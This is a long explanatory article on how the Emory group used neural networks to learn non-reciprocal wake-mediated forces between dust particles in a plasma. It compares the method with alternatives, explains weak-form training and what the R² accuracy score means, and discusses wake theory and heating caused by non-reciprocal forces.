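Yu and colleagues expected forces between pairs to dominate, but a third sphere might also matter. Howe, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma*, cite research showing that a particle's charge and the shape of its wake depend on where its neighbors are. If sphere C changes the charge on sphere B, it also changes B's push on sphere A, so that push no longer depends on A and B alone.

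Yu and colleagues reported failures caused by interactions among several particles in a 2023 conference abstract, but the abstract does not give the pressures, distances or particle numbers at which they happened. In the five recordings in the PNAS paper, the model explains more than 99% of the variation in acceleration. Any forces that involve three or more spheres must therefore be weak in those recordings, or similar enough to the other forces that the networks can fit them together.

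Another network could represent forces among three spheres, and Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues suggest such additions for their own model. To train it, however, the recording would have to cover far more arrangements of the spheres. Each of the 15 spheres has 14 neighbors, which form 91 pairs, so there would be 1,365 three-sphere forces to add to the 210 pair forces. Each three-sphere force would depend on nine inputs (three heights, three identifiers and three separations) instead of five.

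### What the networks were free to find

The design does not fix how the pair force changes with distance. The networks do not contain the screened Coulomb formula, charge, mass or screening length. They could learn a force that fades quickly or slowly, or one that switches from repulsion to attraction. The force could also depend on the height and size of either sphere, and two spheres could exert unequal forces on each other whenever their heights or sizes differed.

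The environment network was equally unconstrained. It did not have to produce a round trap, a force that grew steadily toward the edge, or a force that conserved energy. Requiring energy conservation would have been a mistake because the swirling ions add energy to the spheres as they circle. The drag network could assign any drag coefficient to any identifier, although theory predicts a simple relationship between drag and size.

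The training therefore did not use the two disputed assumptions about charge and screening length. The group tested them afterward by fitting the screened Coulomb formula to the curves the pair network had learned.

### Fitting a known formula

The most direct alternative is to choose a formula for the force and fit its constants to the motion. For 15 spheres, a screened Coulomb force requires 15 charges, 15 masses and one shared screening length. These 31 numbers, each with a physical meaning, would replace the 2,337 in the pair network.

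Because it has so few unknowns, this method can work with little data, though it needs more for spheres in a thin gas than for particles in a liquid. *Inferring interaction potentials from stochastic particle trajectories* (2024) describes tests in which researchers recovered the constants of a known potential from simulated particles. They needed 500 data points when friction was strong enough to make inertia negligible, but 5,000 when inertia mattered, as it does for dust in a plasma.

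The drawback is that a wrong formula still gives an answer. If the Emory group had fitted one screening length to all the pairs, it would have obtained a value, though with a worse fit than separate values would give. The group could not have told from the poor fit whether the screening length, the charges or the shape of the force was wrong.

### Choosing terms from a library

In sparse regression, researchers write down a library of candidate terms, and an algorithm looks for a short combination that fits the motion. Physicists can read the resulting equation and compare it with theory, which they cannot do directly with thousands of network weights.

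Howe and colleagues tested a widely used version, Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics (SINDy), in March 2026. They believe that theirs is the first use of SINDy in dusty plasma research. They simulated two identical particles that repel each other with a screened Coulomb force, and generated 200 trajectories with random starting distances and speeds. They measured distance in screening lengths, so that the correct equation for the separation r was

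acceleration = A × (e⁻ʳ/r + e⁻ʳ/r²),

where A is a constant. They then added random errors to the data.

Their library had ten terms. Two were the separation and the velocity. Four were e⁻ʳ divided by r, r², r³ and r⁴, and the other four had the same form with velocity in place of separation. The velocity terms make no physical sense as a force between these particles, and the researchers included them to see whether the algorithm would remove them. The algorithm fits all the terms, deletes those whose coefficients fall below a threshold, and fits the rest again. It repeats this until no coefficient falls below the threshold.

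With errors of a tenth of a screening length, the results depended on how the researchers handled the noise. When they calculated accelerations directly from the noisy data, one fit omitted the e⁻ʳ/r² term, gave the other correct term a coefficient of 0.586 instead of 1, and added a false velocity term. They got much better results with the weak form, which averages the equation over short time windows. In one such fit, the force contained only the two correct terms, with coefficients of 0.967 and 0.962. The Emory group also used the weak form.

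The weak form did not always remove the false terms. Another fit at the same noise level and threshold included one, e⁻ʳ/r³, with a coefficient of 0.073. Howe and colleagues could recover the true equation with errors of up to a fifth of a screening length, though the coefficients became less accurate as the noise increased.

These limits look achievable in experiments. In Plasmakristall-4, a dusty plasma laboratory on the International Space Station, a tenth of a screening length is about 7 micrometers, or half a camera pixel. In 2022, the Emory group estimated its horizontal tracking error at 4 micrometers, which is less than 1% of the half-millimeter screening length of some of its particle pairs.

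A more serious problem is recognizing the right equation when nobody knows it in advance. Howe and colleagues compared 100 fitted models and found no correlation between how well a model predicted the test data and how close its coefficients were to the true ones. They conclude that this kind of prediction error is a poor guide for choosing among models. This may be partly because they compared the predictions with rates of change calculated from noisy data, whose noise hid the differences between good and bad models.

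The test was also easier than a real experiment because the library contained the exact terms of the true force, including the correct screening length. SINDy adjusts the number in front of each term but not the screening length inside the exponential. In the Emory plasma, the screening length was unknown and differed between pairs, so researchers would have to try many values or include many versions of each term. The terms would then be even more alike, and Howe and colleagues already found theirs similar enough to make the choice difficult.

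Howe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two particles, with a force that was reciprocal and equal in all directions. They say the Emory neural network handles non-reciprocal forces well but lacks "the interpretability and speed" of their method. A network could first find the shape of a force without a library of candidate terms, and sparse regression could then look for a short formula that matches it.

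### Accounting for random motion

Other methods are designed for particles pushed around by random kicks. *Inferring the dynamics of underdamped stochastic systems* (Brückner, Ronceray and Broedersz, 2020) presents one for particles with inertia, called underdamped Langevin inference. It represents the force as a sum of simple functions, such as polynomials or exponentials, and calculates how much each contributes to the measured accelerations.

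The method's main advantage is that it corrects errors that more data would not remove. For a particle with simple drag and random kicks, the obvious calculation gives only two-thirds of the true drag, however short the time between measurements. Errors in the measured positions cause an even larger problem, because calculating acceleration amplifies them. With the corrections, the method works as long as the position error is smaller than the distance a particle moves between measurements. It also estimates the uncertainty of its own results.

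The Emory data would easily meet the condition on position error, since a fast sphere moves between volumes by about 50 times the estimated horizontal error. But random kicks matter less in this experiment, and the Emory equation has no term for them. Such kicks moved a single sphere only about 50 micrometers from its resting place in the group's earlier work, while the stirred spheres strayed 1 or 2 millimeters.

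The difficulty is the number of inputs. Brückner and colleagues recovered the forces in a simulated flock of 27 particles, using eight exponential functions for each of two interactions. Eight were enough because the particles were identical and the strength of each interaction depended only on distance. The Emory pair force depends on five inputs. Using eight functions for each input and including every combination would require 8⁵, or 32,768, coefficients, 14 times as many as the pair network has. Researchers could reduce that number by choosing the functions carefully, but they would need to know something about the force first.

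*Learning the dynamics of cell-cell interactions in confined cell migration* (2020) applied this method to pairs of migrating cells. Like the Emory study, it separated the forces on single particles from the interactions, and it represented each with its own set of functions.

### Graph networks

The Emory model most closely resembles graph neural networks, which represent particles as points and interactions as links between them, and use the same small network for every link. Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues' model, ActiveNet, has one network for the links and another for the particles. Like the Emory model, it assumes that forces add up and that separate networks can learn separate kinds of force.

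ActiveNet also assumes that all particles are identical. This lets researchers combine data from thousands of particles, but in the Emory plasma it would hide any dependence on particle size. ActiveNet is also much larger. Each of its two networks has two layers of 300 neurons, and the connections between those layers alone require about 90,000 adjustable values.

The models also combine the forces differently. In ActiveNet, the particle network receives the sum of the link network's outputs and can rescale or mix them before it predicts the motion. Researchers must undo this transformation to obtain the force between two particles. The Emory model adds the pair forces directly to the other terms, so dividing the pair network's output by the separation gives the reduced force.

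Some graph networks do distinguish between particles. In *A Graph Neural Network Simulation of Dispersed Systems*, Hashemi and Izadkhah (2024) simulated spheres of different sizes sinking through a liquid and gave their network each sphere's radius. This approach works only when researchers know each particle's radius.

Allier and colleagues instead let the network learn the differences between particles. They gave each particle two adjustable numbers and trained these along with the network's weights until the model reproduced the motion. In a simulation of 960 particles that attracted each other by gravity, they recovered the particles' 16 different masses almost exactly. They built on work by Lemos and colleagues, who in 2023 recovered the law of gravity and the masses of bodies in the solar system from the bodies' positions over time.

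Yu and colleagues say their model differs from earlier methods partly because it treats particles as individuals. Lemos's and Allier's groups also did this, but the Emory group applied the idea to a laboratory system with unknown, non-reciprocal forces. The Emory group distinguished particles by their measured height, while the other two groups used adjustable numbers. Using a measurement leaves less to learn in training, which helps when there are only 15 particles, but it requires a visible property that varies with particle size.

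Learned labels also need a lot of data. When Allier and colleagues gave every simulated particle slightly different properties, 250 time steps were too few to recover those properties, but 1,000 were enough. Missing particles harmed the results more than noise did. In a test with three types of particle, the model identified the types perfectly from complete data, but its accuracy fell to 67% when the researchers removed a tenth of the particles. The Emory equation could have the same kind of error, because it has no term for the force from a sphere that the camera missed.

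## Training on noisy positions and reading the accuracy score

The networks learn by comparing their combined output with the spheres' accelerations, but the camera recorded only positions. The group would have to differentiate the positions once to get velocities and again to get accelerations, and each step magnifies the measurement errors.

### How small position errors become large acceleration errors

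The simplest estimate of a sphere's acceleration uses three consecutive positions, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with a time Δ between them:

acceleration ≈ (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃) / Δ²

In the Emory recordings, Δ is 5 milliseconds, so dividing by Δ² multiplies the numerator by 40,000. If the software places a stationary sphere 5 micrometers too far to the right in the second volume, the numerator is −0.01 millimeters and the sphere seems to accelerate to the left at 400 millimeters per second squared. For comparison, a sphere that circles 3 millimeters from the center twice a second has a real acceleration of 474 millimeters per second squared.

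If all three positions have independent random errors of 5 micrometers, the typical error in the acceleration is 490 millimeters per second squared, which is more than the circling sphere's real acceleration. The velocity, calculated from the first and third positions, is much less sensitive, with a typical error of 0.7 millimeters per second, or 2% of the sphere's speed. Using a faster camera to halve the time between volumes would quadruple the error in the acceleration.

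The 5-micrometer figure comes from Yu and colleagues, who added random errors of that size to simulated positions when testing their method. It is close to the group's 2022 estimate of 4 micrometers and consistent with Yu's thesis, which describes the tracking as accurate to less than a pixel.

### Moving the derivatives onto a smooth curve

The group avoided differentiating the positions by using the weak form, which averages both sides of the equation of motion over a short time window. The middle of the window counts more than the ends. If t runs from −1 at the start of the window to 1 at the end, the weight is

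w(t) = (1 − t²)²

multiplied by a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. Both the weight and its slope, w′ = −4t(1 − t²), are zero at the two ends.

Integration by parts is a rule of calculus that moves a derivative from one factor of a product to the other. Using it twice on the averaged acceleration gives

∫ w x″ dt = [w x′] − [w′ x] + ∫ w″ x dt

Each square bracket stands for a value at the end of the window minus the value at the start. Because w and w′ are zero at both ends, the brackets vanish, which leaves

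∫ w x″ dt = ∫ (12t² − 4) x dt

The right side contains the positions but none of their derivatives. Only the weight has to be differentiated, and it is an exact formula with no noise.

The factor 12t² − 4 is negative in the middle of the window and positive near the ends, so the integral compares the sphere's position in the middle with its earlier and later positions. The three-point formula does the same, but with three volumes over 10 milliseconds instead of 17 over 80 milliseconds. The integral is exactly zero for a sphere that stands still or moves at constant velocity. With random position errors of 5 micrometers, the typical error in the averaged acceleration is about 5 millimeters per second squared, roughly a ninetieth of the error from the three-point formula.

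Most of this improvement comes from the longer time span. The three-point formula would have an error of only about 8 millimeters per second squared if its positions were 40 milliseconds apart. But the result would be an average over 80 milliseconds, so it shouldn't be compared with the force at a single moment. In the weak form, the software calculates the model's forces at every volume in the window and averages them with the same weighting as the acceleration, so both sides of the equation cover the same time span.

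The drag term contains the velocity, so it needs only one integration by parts. This step is simple because each sphere's drag coefficient is constant in the model. If the coefficient changed as the sphere moved, the integration would produce an extra term.

The method is also useful for other noisy experiments. Reinbold, Kageorge and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning from noisy, incomplete, high-dimensional experimental data*, used it to find the equation for a thin layer of conducting liquid stirred by magnets and an electric current. They estimate that differentiating the measured velocities directly would have required measurements spaced two to three times as closely. They trace the technique to earlier work on simpler equations, including a 1954 report for NASA's predecessor. The Emory group took the method from a 2019 paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague.

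### What the averaging removes

In the Emory experiments, the spheres bob up and down about 25 times a second, or once every 40 milliseconds. The 80-millisecond window therefore covers two full cycles, in which the upward and downward accelerations almost cancel. With this weight, only about 3% of the bobbing acceleration remains after averaging, compared with 98% of the acceleration for a horizontal orbit that takes half a second. The group inferred only horizontal forces partly for this reason and partly because the vertical forces are so strong.

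The fit ignores the vertical acceleration, but the networks can still learn how the horizontal forces change with height because the camera records eight volumes in each vertical cycle.

The window length is a compromise. Doubling it would reduce the effect of random position errors by a factor of almost six but blur the horizontal motion more. The sphere circling 3 millimeters from the center already travels about 3 millimeters in 80 milliseconds, so its distance from a neighbor can change considerably within one window. A single window shows only the average effect of the forces at all those distances, so the networks have to infer the force at each distance from many overlapping windows with different arrangements of the spheres.

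### How the training counts errors

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's averaged forces are from the averaged accelerations. The usual loss is the sum of the squared errors. A single tracking mistake can then have a large influence, because an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

Yu and colleagues used the Huber loss, which grows with the square of an error up to a threshold and only linearly beyond it. In the standard version, an error ten times the threshold counts 19 times as much as an error at the threshold, instead of the 100 times it would count if all errors were squared. The group set the threshold at a quarter of the typical acceleration, about 2.5 times the average error it expected from a good fit, and called this choice arbitrary.

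The loss also penalizes large weights in the pair and environment networks. Large weights let a network's output change abruptly, so the penalty favors smoother forces and makes it harder for the networks to fit noise. The penalty can also flatten a real force that changes steeply.

Fully training the model takes two to three hours on a desktop computer. For 15 spheres, the software calculates 210 pair forces at each of the 15 volumes inside a window (the two end volumes have zero weight). That makes 3,150 calculations for each moment in the recording, or about 31 million for one pass through the data, and training takes many passes.

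Training time grows as the square of the number of particles, because every particle acts on every other one. If 15 particles take two to three hours, 100 particles filmed for the same length of time would take roughly four to six days. Yu and colleagues note that ignoring the forces between distant particles would make the time grow only in proportion to the number of particles, but the results would be somewhat less accurate.

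### How much information the recording contains

The 15-sphere recording provides almost 90 components of acceleration for each of the model's adjustable values, but neighboring components are far from independent. The window moves forward by one volume at a time, so consecutive windows share 16 of their 17 volumes, and an error in one position affects every window that contains it. Only 617 windows fit into the recording's 9,880 volumes without overlapping. They contain 18,510 components of acceleration, or between five and six for each adjustable value.

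Even windows that do not overlap are related, because the spheres keep circling through the same region. If they circle about twice a second, as they did in the group's 2023 test, each completes about 100 orbits during the recording. There is no simple way to count how much new information the orbits add, because it depends on how much the spheres' arrangement changes from one orbit to the next.

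### Testing on stretches the model has not seen

A model with thousands of adjustable values can match its training data by fitting the noise in it. To check for this, the group divided each recording into ten consecutive sections, each about five seconds long in the 15-sphere run. They trained a model on nine sections and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until each section had been the test section once. This ten-fold cross-validation produced ten models for each experiment.

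Splitting the recording into consecutive sections makes the test much stricter than picking volumes at random. With a random split, almost every test window would overlap with training windows, so a model could score well by learning their noise. Consecutive sections limit this overlap to windows near the boundaries. The group left no gap between training and test sections, but only about 3% of the test windows in the 15-sphere run overlap with training data.

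The time split also tests for drift. If the gas pressure or the plasma changed noticeably during a recording, a model trained on the other nine sections would probably do worse on the tenth. The good results in all five experiments suggest no large drift. The test is less sensitive to slow, steady changes, because most test sections have training data from before and after them.

All the training and test data for a model come from the same recording, with the same spheres in the same plasma. The test therefore shows whether the learned rules hold at other moments in that recording, but not whether they would hold for a new set of spheres or after the experimenters restarted the plasma.

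### What "99% accuracy" means

The group measures the fit with the score R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared accelerations)

Both sums in R² use the averaged accelerations in the test sections. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that always predicted zero acceleration would score 0. Unlike the Huber loss, R² does not reduce the weight of large errors. The scores for the five experiments, each an average over ten models, range from 0.9912 to 0.9963.

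Because the formula squares the errors, 1 − R² makes them look small. The square root of 1 − R² gives the typical error as a share of the typical acceleration, as Yu and colleagues point out.

| Case | R² | Typical error, √(1 − R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with the lowest score | 0.9912 | 9.4% |
| Experiment with the highest score | 0.9963 | 6.1% |
| Simulated plasma | 0.9989 | 3.3% |
| Score needed for a 1% error | 0.9999 | 1.0% |

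Nemenman told Emory News that the group can describe the forces "with an accuracy of more than 99%". In their 2023 conference abstract, Yu and colleagues had explained the figure more precisely as R², the share of the variance in acceleration that the model predicts. The typical error in acceleration is 6% to 9%. R² does not directly measure the error in the individual forces, so the figure does not show that they are within 1% of their true values, though many readers will take it that way.

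Some of that 6% to 9% comes from the measurements, because the accelerations used to check the model contain tracking errors. The paper gives a horizontal resolution of 50 micrometers. If the random error in each position were that large, the averaged accelerations would be off by about 50 millimeters per second squared, and even a perfect model could score only about 0.98 for a sphere circling 3 millimeters from the center twice a second. The scores above 0.99 are therefore further evidence that the position error was much smaller than a pixel.

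R² is also a poor guide to how far ahead the model could predict the spheres' motion. The networks receive the measured positions at every moment and calculate only the forces at that moment. In a forecast, they would have to use predicted positions instead, and small errors would build up with each step.

### Why a good total can hide wrong forces

A model can score well on the total force even if its estimates of the separate forces contain errors that cancel each other. It can also get a force quite wrong without changing the score much if that force contributes little to the acceleration. Suppose the pair forces produced a tenth of the variance in acceleration, and the model got their combined push on each sphere wrong by 30%, with everything else correct. The squared error would be 0.3² × 0.1, or 0.009 of the variance, and R² would still be 0.991. Pair forces fade within a few millimeters,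 so they are weak most of the time, and the close encounters that provide the most information about them may have little influence on the overall score.

Reinbold and colleagues had the same problem with their fluid. One term they considered for their equation is zero whenever the liquid neither expands nor contracts, which was nearly true in their experiment. They could have multiplied that term by any number and gotten a different equation that fit the data just as well.

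The Emory group's simulation allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers set the forces themselves. The model scored 0.9989, higher than in any of the real experiments. The pair forces it learned were within 10% of the true ones, which is a good result but much less precise than a reader might expect from the score.

### What the error bars leave out

The error bars on the group's forces, masses and charges show how much the results differ among the ten models. They include the effects of noise and of changes in the plasma during the recording. Yu and colleagues state that the error bars do not include bias, an error that shifts the results of all ten models in the same direction.

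All ten models share the same structure and assumptions, so they could agree closely and still be wrong. For example, if a sphere's wake pulled its neighbors sideways, every model would leave out that pull and might distort other forces to make up for it. In the simulation, the charges the group calculated from the learned forces tended to be 5% to 10% too low, and closer agreement among the models would not have removed that error.

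The error bars may also understate random errors. Any two of the ten models share eight of their nine training sections, so their results should be similar even if the data are noisy. For a simple average of ten independent sections, leaving out one section at a time gives results whose spread is only about a third of the average's real uncertainty. The correction for neural networks is harder to calculate, partly because their random starting weights add to the spread.

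Repeated experiments would give a better estimate of the uncertainty. Reinbold and colleagues fitted their equation to 30 different samples of each recording, and the results varied much less within a recording than between recordings of similar flows. They concluded that the spread within one recording may understate the true uncertainty, although small differences between the experiments could explain part of the variation. The Emory group made three recordings at the same pressure but with different numbers of spheres, so it could not make the same comparison. It checked for bias instead by estimating each sphere's mass twice, once from the pair forces and once from the drag.

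## Measuring the non-reciprocal forces

Once trained, the pair network gives the reduced force between any two spheres in a recording, at any heights and separation. Yu and colleagues could therefore hold two spheres at chosen heights on a computer and change only the distance between them, which they could not do in the chamber.

### Reading a force curve from the network

To find how sphere 2 pushes sphere 1, the researchers fix the two heights, z₁ and z₂, and the two size identifiers, s₁ and s₂. They then step through values of the horizontal separation ρ and divide the network's output, g, by ρ to get the reduced force:

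f₁₂(ρ) = g(ρ, z₁, z₂, s₁, s₂) / ρ

For the push of sphere 1 on sphere 2, they swap the heights and identifiers:

f₂₁(ρ) = g(ρ, z₂, z₁, s₂, s₁) / ρ

The published curves are averages over the ten models from the cross-validation.

Yu and colleagues show the results for two light spheres in the 15-sphere run. Their average heights were 0.234 and 0.232 millimeters, measured from a zero level within the group, about 4 millimeters above the electrode. Because these heights are so similar, the spheres have nearly the same mass, and any large difference between their reduced forces comes from a difference between the forces themselves.

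| Height of lower sphere (mm) | Height of upper sphere (mm) | Horizontal forces at short range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | The spheres repel each other equally |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | Both repel, but the push on the upper sphere is about twice as strong |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | The upper sphere attracts the lower one, which still repels the upper one |

In the second case, the factor of two applies at the shortest separation plotted. The two curves differ clearly below about 0.6 millimeters and converge at larger distances. Nemenman's summary in Emory News, that the leading particle attracts the trailing one, fits only the third case, because with a smaller difference in height the leading particle weakly repels the trailing one.

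The force also depends on how deep the pair sits in the sheath. With both spheres at the same height and 0.5 millimeters apart, the force is nearly constant in the upper part of the range, then more than doubles over the next 0.2 millimeters down. Yu and colleagues attribute most of this rise to the spheres' charge, which increases as they sink into the sheath. If charge were the only cause, each sphere's charge would have to grow by about 40% to double the force, because the force depends on the product of the two charges.

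But that change in charge cannot make the two forces unequal. If the lower sphere carries more charge, the force on both spheres grows equally. Something other than the spheres' own charges must therefore act on them to produce the difference.

### How a wake makes the forces unequal

A simple model of the ion wake reproduces all three cases. Suppose each sphere carries 10,000 electron charges and has a positive point charge 45% as large fixed 0.2 millimeters below it. These wake values are illustrative, not measured. The spheres are 0.3 millimeters apart horizontally. Ignoring screening, Coulomb's law gives these horizontal forces in femtonewtons (thousandths of a trillionth of a newton), rounded to the nearest 10:

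| Heights (mm) | Repulsion between spheres | Pull of upper wake on lower sphere | Net push on lower sphere | Pull of lower wake on upper sphere | Net push on upper sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 260 | 70 | 190 | 70 | 190 |
| 0.15 and 0.30 | 180 | 110 | 70 | 30 | 150 |
| 0.05 and 0.35 | 90 | 100 | −10 | 20 | 70 |

When the spheres are level, each is the same distance from the other's wake, so the wakes weaken both pushes equally.

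When one sphere rises to 0.30 millimeters, its wake is at 0.10, almost level with the lower sphere at 0.15. The lower sphere is now closer to this wake than to the upper sphere, and the wake pulls it almost entirely horizontally. The lower sphere's wake is at −0.05 millimeters, too far below the upper sphere to pull it much. The net push on the upper sphere is therefore about twice the net push on the lower one.

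With the spheres at 0.05 and 0.35 millimeters, the direct repulsion is weaker and acts more vertically, so its horizontal part falls to 90 femtonewtons. The upper sphere's wake is still close to the lower sphere and pulls it sideways with a force of 100 femtonewtons. The lower sphere therefore moves toward the upper one, even though both are negatively charged.

The model also explains why the two curves meet at larger distances. At 0.6 millimeters, the differences in height are small compared with the horizontal distance, so each sphere is in nearly the same position relative to the other's wake. In the second case, the difference between the two forces falls from about 80 femtonewtons at 0.3 millimeters to 10 at 0.6.

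A real wake is a cloud of moving ions, and it can also reduce the charge on a sphere that enters it. The network cannot separate this loss of charge from the wake's pull, because it learns only the total effect of one sphere on the other. In the simple model, a loss of charge on the lower sphere would weaken both forces without changing their ratio.

### Which results the design guaranteed

As the network's design requires, the two light spheres push each other almost equally at equal heights, so that result is not a discovery.

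Yu and colleagues also compared two spheres of different sizes at the same height, one of the light spheres and a heavier one with an average height of −0.053 millimeters. The network was free to give them unrelated curves, but the reduced force on the light sphere was 2.6 times that on the heavy one at every separation, within the error bars. Equal and opposite forces would produce this pattern if the heavy sphere had 2.6 times the mass. Forces that differed by a constant factor would also give curves of the same shape, so a separate measurement of the masses is needed to tell whether the forces are equal.

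Nothing in the design determined which sphere would feel the stronger push or whether the force could become attractive, so the results at different heights come from the data. The curves have the signs and order of strength that wake theory predicts, although the networks include no model of a wake.

### Where the curves are weakest

The network returns a force for any inputs, including arrangements that the spheres rarely or never formed. The attraction appears in a region with little data. In the 15-sphere run, a typical sphere deviated 0.12 millimeters from its average height. If the heights of the two light spheres varied independently and followed a bell curve, one sphere would be below 0.05 millimeters while the other was above 0.35 millimeters only about 2% of the time.

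The spheres would also have to be close together, and two spheres moving at random through a region 10 millimeters across would be within 0.6 millimeters of each other a little over 1% of the time. Together, the two estimates leave about three of the recording's 9,880 volumes. This figure is rough because repulsion keeps the spheres apart while the trap crowds them together. The network can also learn from other pairs, because the recording includes five spheres of nearly the same size. Even so, the attractive curve must rely heavily on the network extending patterns from more common arrangements.

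The spheres' vertical motion adds to the difficulty. Each 80-millisecond averaging window covers two full up-and-down cycles, so the higher of two spheres may become the lower one within a single window.

The comparison between the light and heavy spheres has a similar weakness. At 0.15 millimeters, the heavy sphere is 0.2 millimeters above its average height, which it would reach only about 5% of the time.

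The error bars may not reveal these problems, because all ten models fill gaps in the data with similarly smooth curves. The simulation could provide a better test, since the researchers know the true forces at every height, but the agreement they report, within 10%, is for spheres at equal heights. Other researchers could use the published code and simulated trajectories to make the same comparison at unequal heights. The other four recordings contain even less information about how height affects the forces, because their spheres moved less vertically.

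The result at heights of 0.15 and 0.30 millimeters is better supported, because both are within 0.1 millimeters of the spheres' average heights and the spheres passed through them often.

### Wake theory and earlier experiments

Physicists had predicted these effects three decades earlier. *Experimental study of the nonreciprocal effective interactions between microparticles* (Lisin, Petrov and colleagues, 2020) traces the first theories and simulations of wakes in dusty plasmas to Vladimirov's and Schweigert's groups in 1995 and 1996. Hundreds of theoretical studies followed.

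Experiments soon showed that the attraction acts in one direction. Takahashi's and Melzer's groups moved particles with lasers and watched how neighboring particles responded. In 2003, Hebner, Riley and Marder used a particle moving under gravity as a probe to estimate the horizontal pull of a wake. The attraction is strong enough to hold like-charged particles in vertical pairs, even though the sheath's electric field squeezes them toward the same height, as *Alignments of a Microparticle Pair in a Glow Discharge* describes.

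Lisin and colleagues made the most direct measurement before the Emory study. They floated one plastic sphere above another, each 8.89 micrometers wide, inside a glass box 12.7 millimeters across and filmed them from the side for 50 seconds at 250 frames a second. The argon pressure was 9 to 37 pascals, compared with about 1 in the Emory study. The researchers left the spheres to tremble randomly and analyzed the frequencies of that motion, which depend on how the force on each sphere changes when the other moves slightly.

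At every pressure and power the researchers tried, the upper sphere pulled the lower one back underneath when the lower one moved sideways, but the lower sphere pushed the upper one farther away when the upper one moved. They did not have to assume a formula for the force, so their finding of one-way attraction did not depend on a particular model of the wake.

They also found that at high power, the lower sphere had lost about 25% of its charge, which they attribute to the upper sphere's wake focusing ions onto it. Even charge changes of 0.1% to 1% could distort the measured vertical force, because the sphere's charge also determines how strongly the sheath holds it up. An attraction could then look like a repulsion. The Emory group avoided this problem by measuring only horizontal forces.

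Like other experiments with trembling particles, this one measured the slope of the force near a single arrangement. The spheres rested between 0.16 and 0.96 millimeters apart, but the researchers varied that distance by changing the pressure and power, which also changed the plasma. The Emory curves show how the force between a particular pair varies with distance while the plasma stays the same, even when the two spheres differ in size.

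The measurement of the non-reciprocal forces is the new part of the result. In the PNAS paper, Yu and colleagues say they "verified theoretical predictions" of non-reciprocal and attractive forces. Nemenman told Emory News that some physicists had expected these forces but that no precise approximation of them existed.

### What unequal forces do to energy

Non-reciprocal forces are common outside dusty plasmas. The review *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) lists examples between particles that interact through moving fluids or sound waves, and between moving electric charges. These forces matter because they can turn energy from the surroundings into motion.

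The simple wake model shows how. Keep one sphere 0.15 millimeters higher than the other and take the pair through four steps:

1. With the spheres 0.3 millimeters apart, the pair drifts 0.1 millimeters sideways in the direction of its net force. That force is about 80 femtonewtons, so the pair gains 0.008 femtojoules.
2. The spheres move apart to 0.6 millimeters, with their midpoint staying still.
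3. The pair drifts back 0.1 millimeters. The net force against it is now only 10 femtonewtons, so it loses 0.001 femtojoules.
4. The spheres return to their original separation, which cancels the energy gained or lost in step 2.

The spheres are back where they started with an extra 0.007 femtojoules of energy, more than 1,000 times the average kinetic energy of a gas atom at room temperature. If the forces were equal and opposite, the net force on the pair would be zero, so steps 1 and 3 would add no energy. Running the loop backward would remove the same energy from the pair, so the gain depends on the spheres moving in the right order.

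Ivlev, Bartnick and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Mechanics where Newton’s Third Law is Broken*, worked out what such forces do to large groups of particles. In a 2014 preprint of the work, *Statistical mechanics for non-reciprocal forces*, they consider two types of particle, A and B. They split the force between an A and a B into an ordinary part, F, and a non-reciprocal part that is Δ times as large:

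- Force on A = (1 + Δ) × F
- Force on B = (1 − Δ) × F, in the opposite direction

When one force is twice the other, as with the Emory spheres at their closest, Δ = 1/3. If Δ is greater than 1, the force on B changes sign and both forces point the same way, as they do when the upper sphere attracts the lower one.

If Δ is the same at every distance, the system behaves much like an ordinary one. Dividing the mass of each A by 1 + Δ and the mass of each B by 1 − Δ makes the equations look as if the forces between them were equal and opposite. A quantity similar to energy is then conserved. But the two types settle at different temperatures, meaning different average kinetic energies, with the ratio

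T_A / T_B = (1 + Δ) / (1 − Δ)

For Δ = 1/3, type A would be twice as hot as type B. In an ordinary mixture, collisions would even out the temperatures.

If Δ changes with distance, no such conserved quantity exists, and the particles keep gaining energy. Ivlev and colleagues calculated that the temperature eventually rises in proportion to time to the power 2/3, so it quadruples when the time increases eightfold. They confirmed this in a simulation of 40,000 particles, in which one type of particle ended up about three times as hot as the other. Friction with a surrounding gas stops the growth, because the gas removes energy faster as the particles heat up.

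The Emory curves are of this second kind, since the ratio of the two forces falls from about 2 at short range to nearly 1 beyond 0.6 millimeters. Ivlev and colleagues had already said that wake forces generally vary this way. But their temperature formulas do not apply directly to the Emory spheres, because two similar spheres can exchange roles whenever they pass each other vertically. In the theory, a particle is always an A or always a B, as in a plasma with two layers of dust at different heights.

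Experimenters have seen such heating in larger systems. *Self-sustained non-equilibrium co-existence of fluid and solid states* describes a dust crystal whose center stayed molten while the rest remained solid, and attributes the heat to non-reciprocal forces.

### Clusters that melt by themselves

In February 2026, Burton's group reported in *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) that these forces can melt a crystal of only two or three particles. A Coulomb cluster is a small group of charged particles that repel each other while a trap holds them together. The particles usually settle into a regular pattern. The researchers, who included Yu, floated 2, 3, 7 or 18 nearly identical spheres in a chamber like the one in the PNAS study, and the pattern rotated as a whole.

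The clusters kept an orderly pattern most of the time. Every few tens of seconds, however, their kinetic energy rose sharply, though the researchers did nothing to trigger it. The pattern broke apart, and the spheres flew around like gas particles until gas drag slowed them and the pattern formed again.

Three-dimensional tracking showed which motions grew before the melting. In the three-sphere cluster, the triangle expanded and contracted 7.42 times a second, a motion called the breathing mode. The whole cluster also bobbed up and down 14.57 times a second, almost twice as often. The bobbing changes the spheres' charge and therefore how strongly they repel each other. Because this happens about twice in each breathing cycle, it can make the breathing grow, an effect physicists call parametric coupling. A child can pump a swing in a similar way, by squatting and standing twice in each full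 swing.

Parametric coupling does not require non-reciprocal forces, and it often stops by itself because the frequency changes slightly as the oscillation grows. The researchers propose that the wakes keep it going. Even when two spheres are level and their horizontal forces are equal, each is pulled down toward the other's wake. In the simple wake model, this downward pull on each sphere is about 44 femtonewtons when they are 0.3 millimeters apart, but only 8 femtonewtons at 0.6 millimeters. The cluster therefore gets a downward tug each time it contracts.

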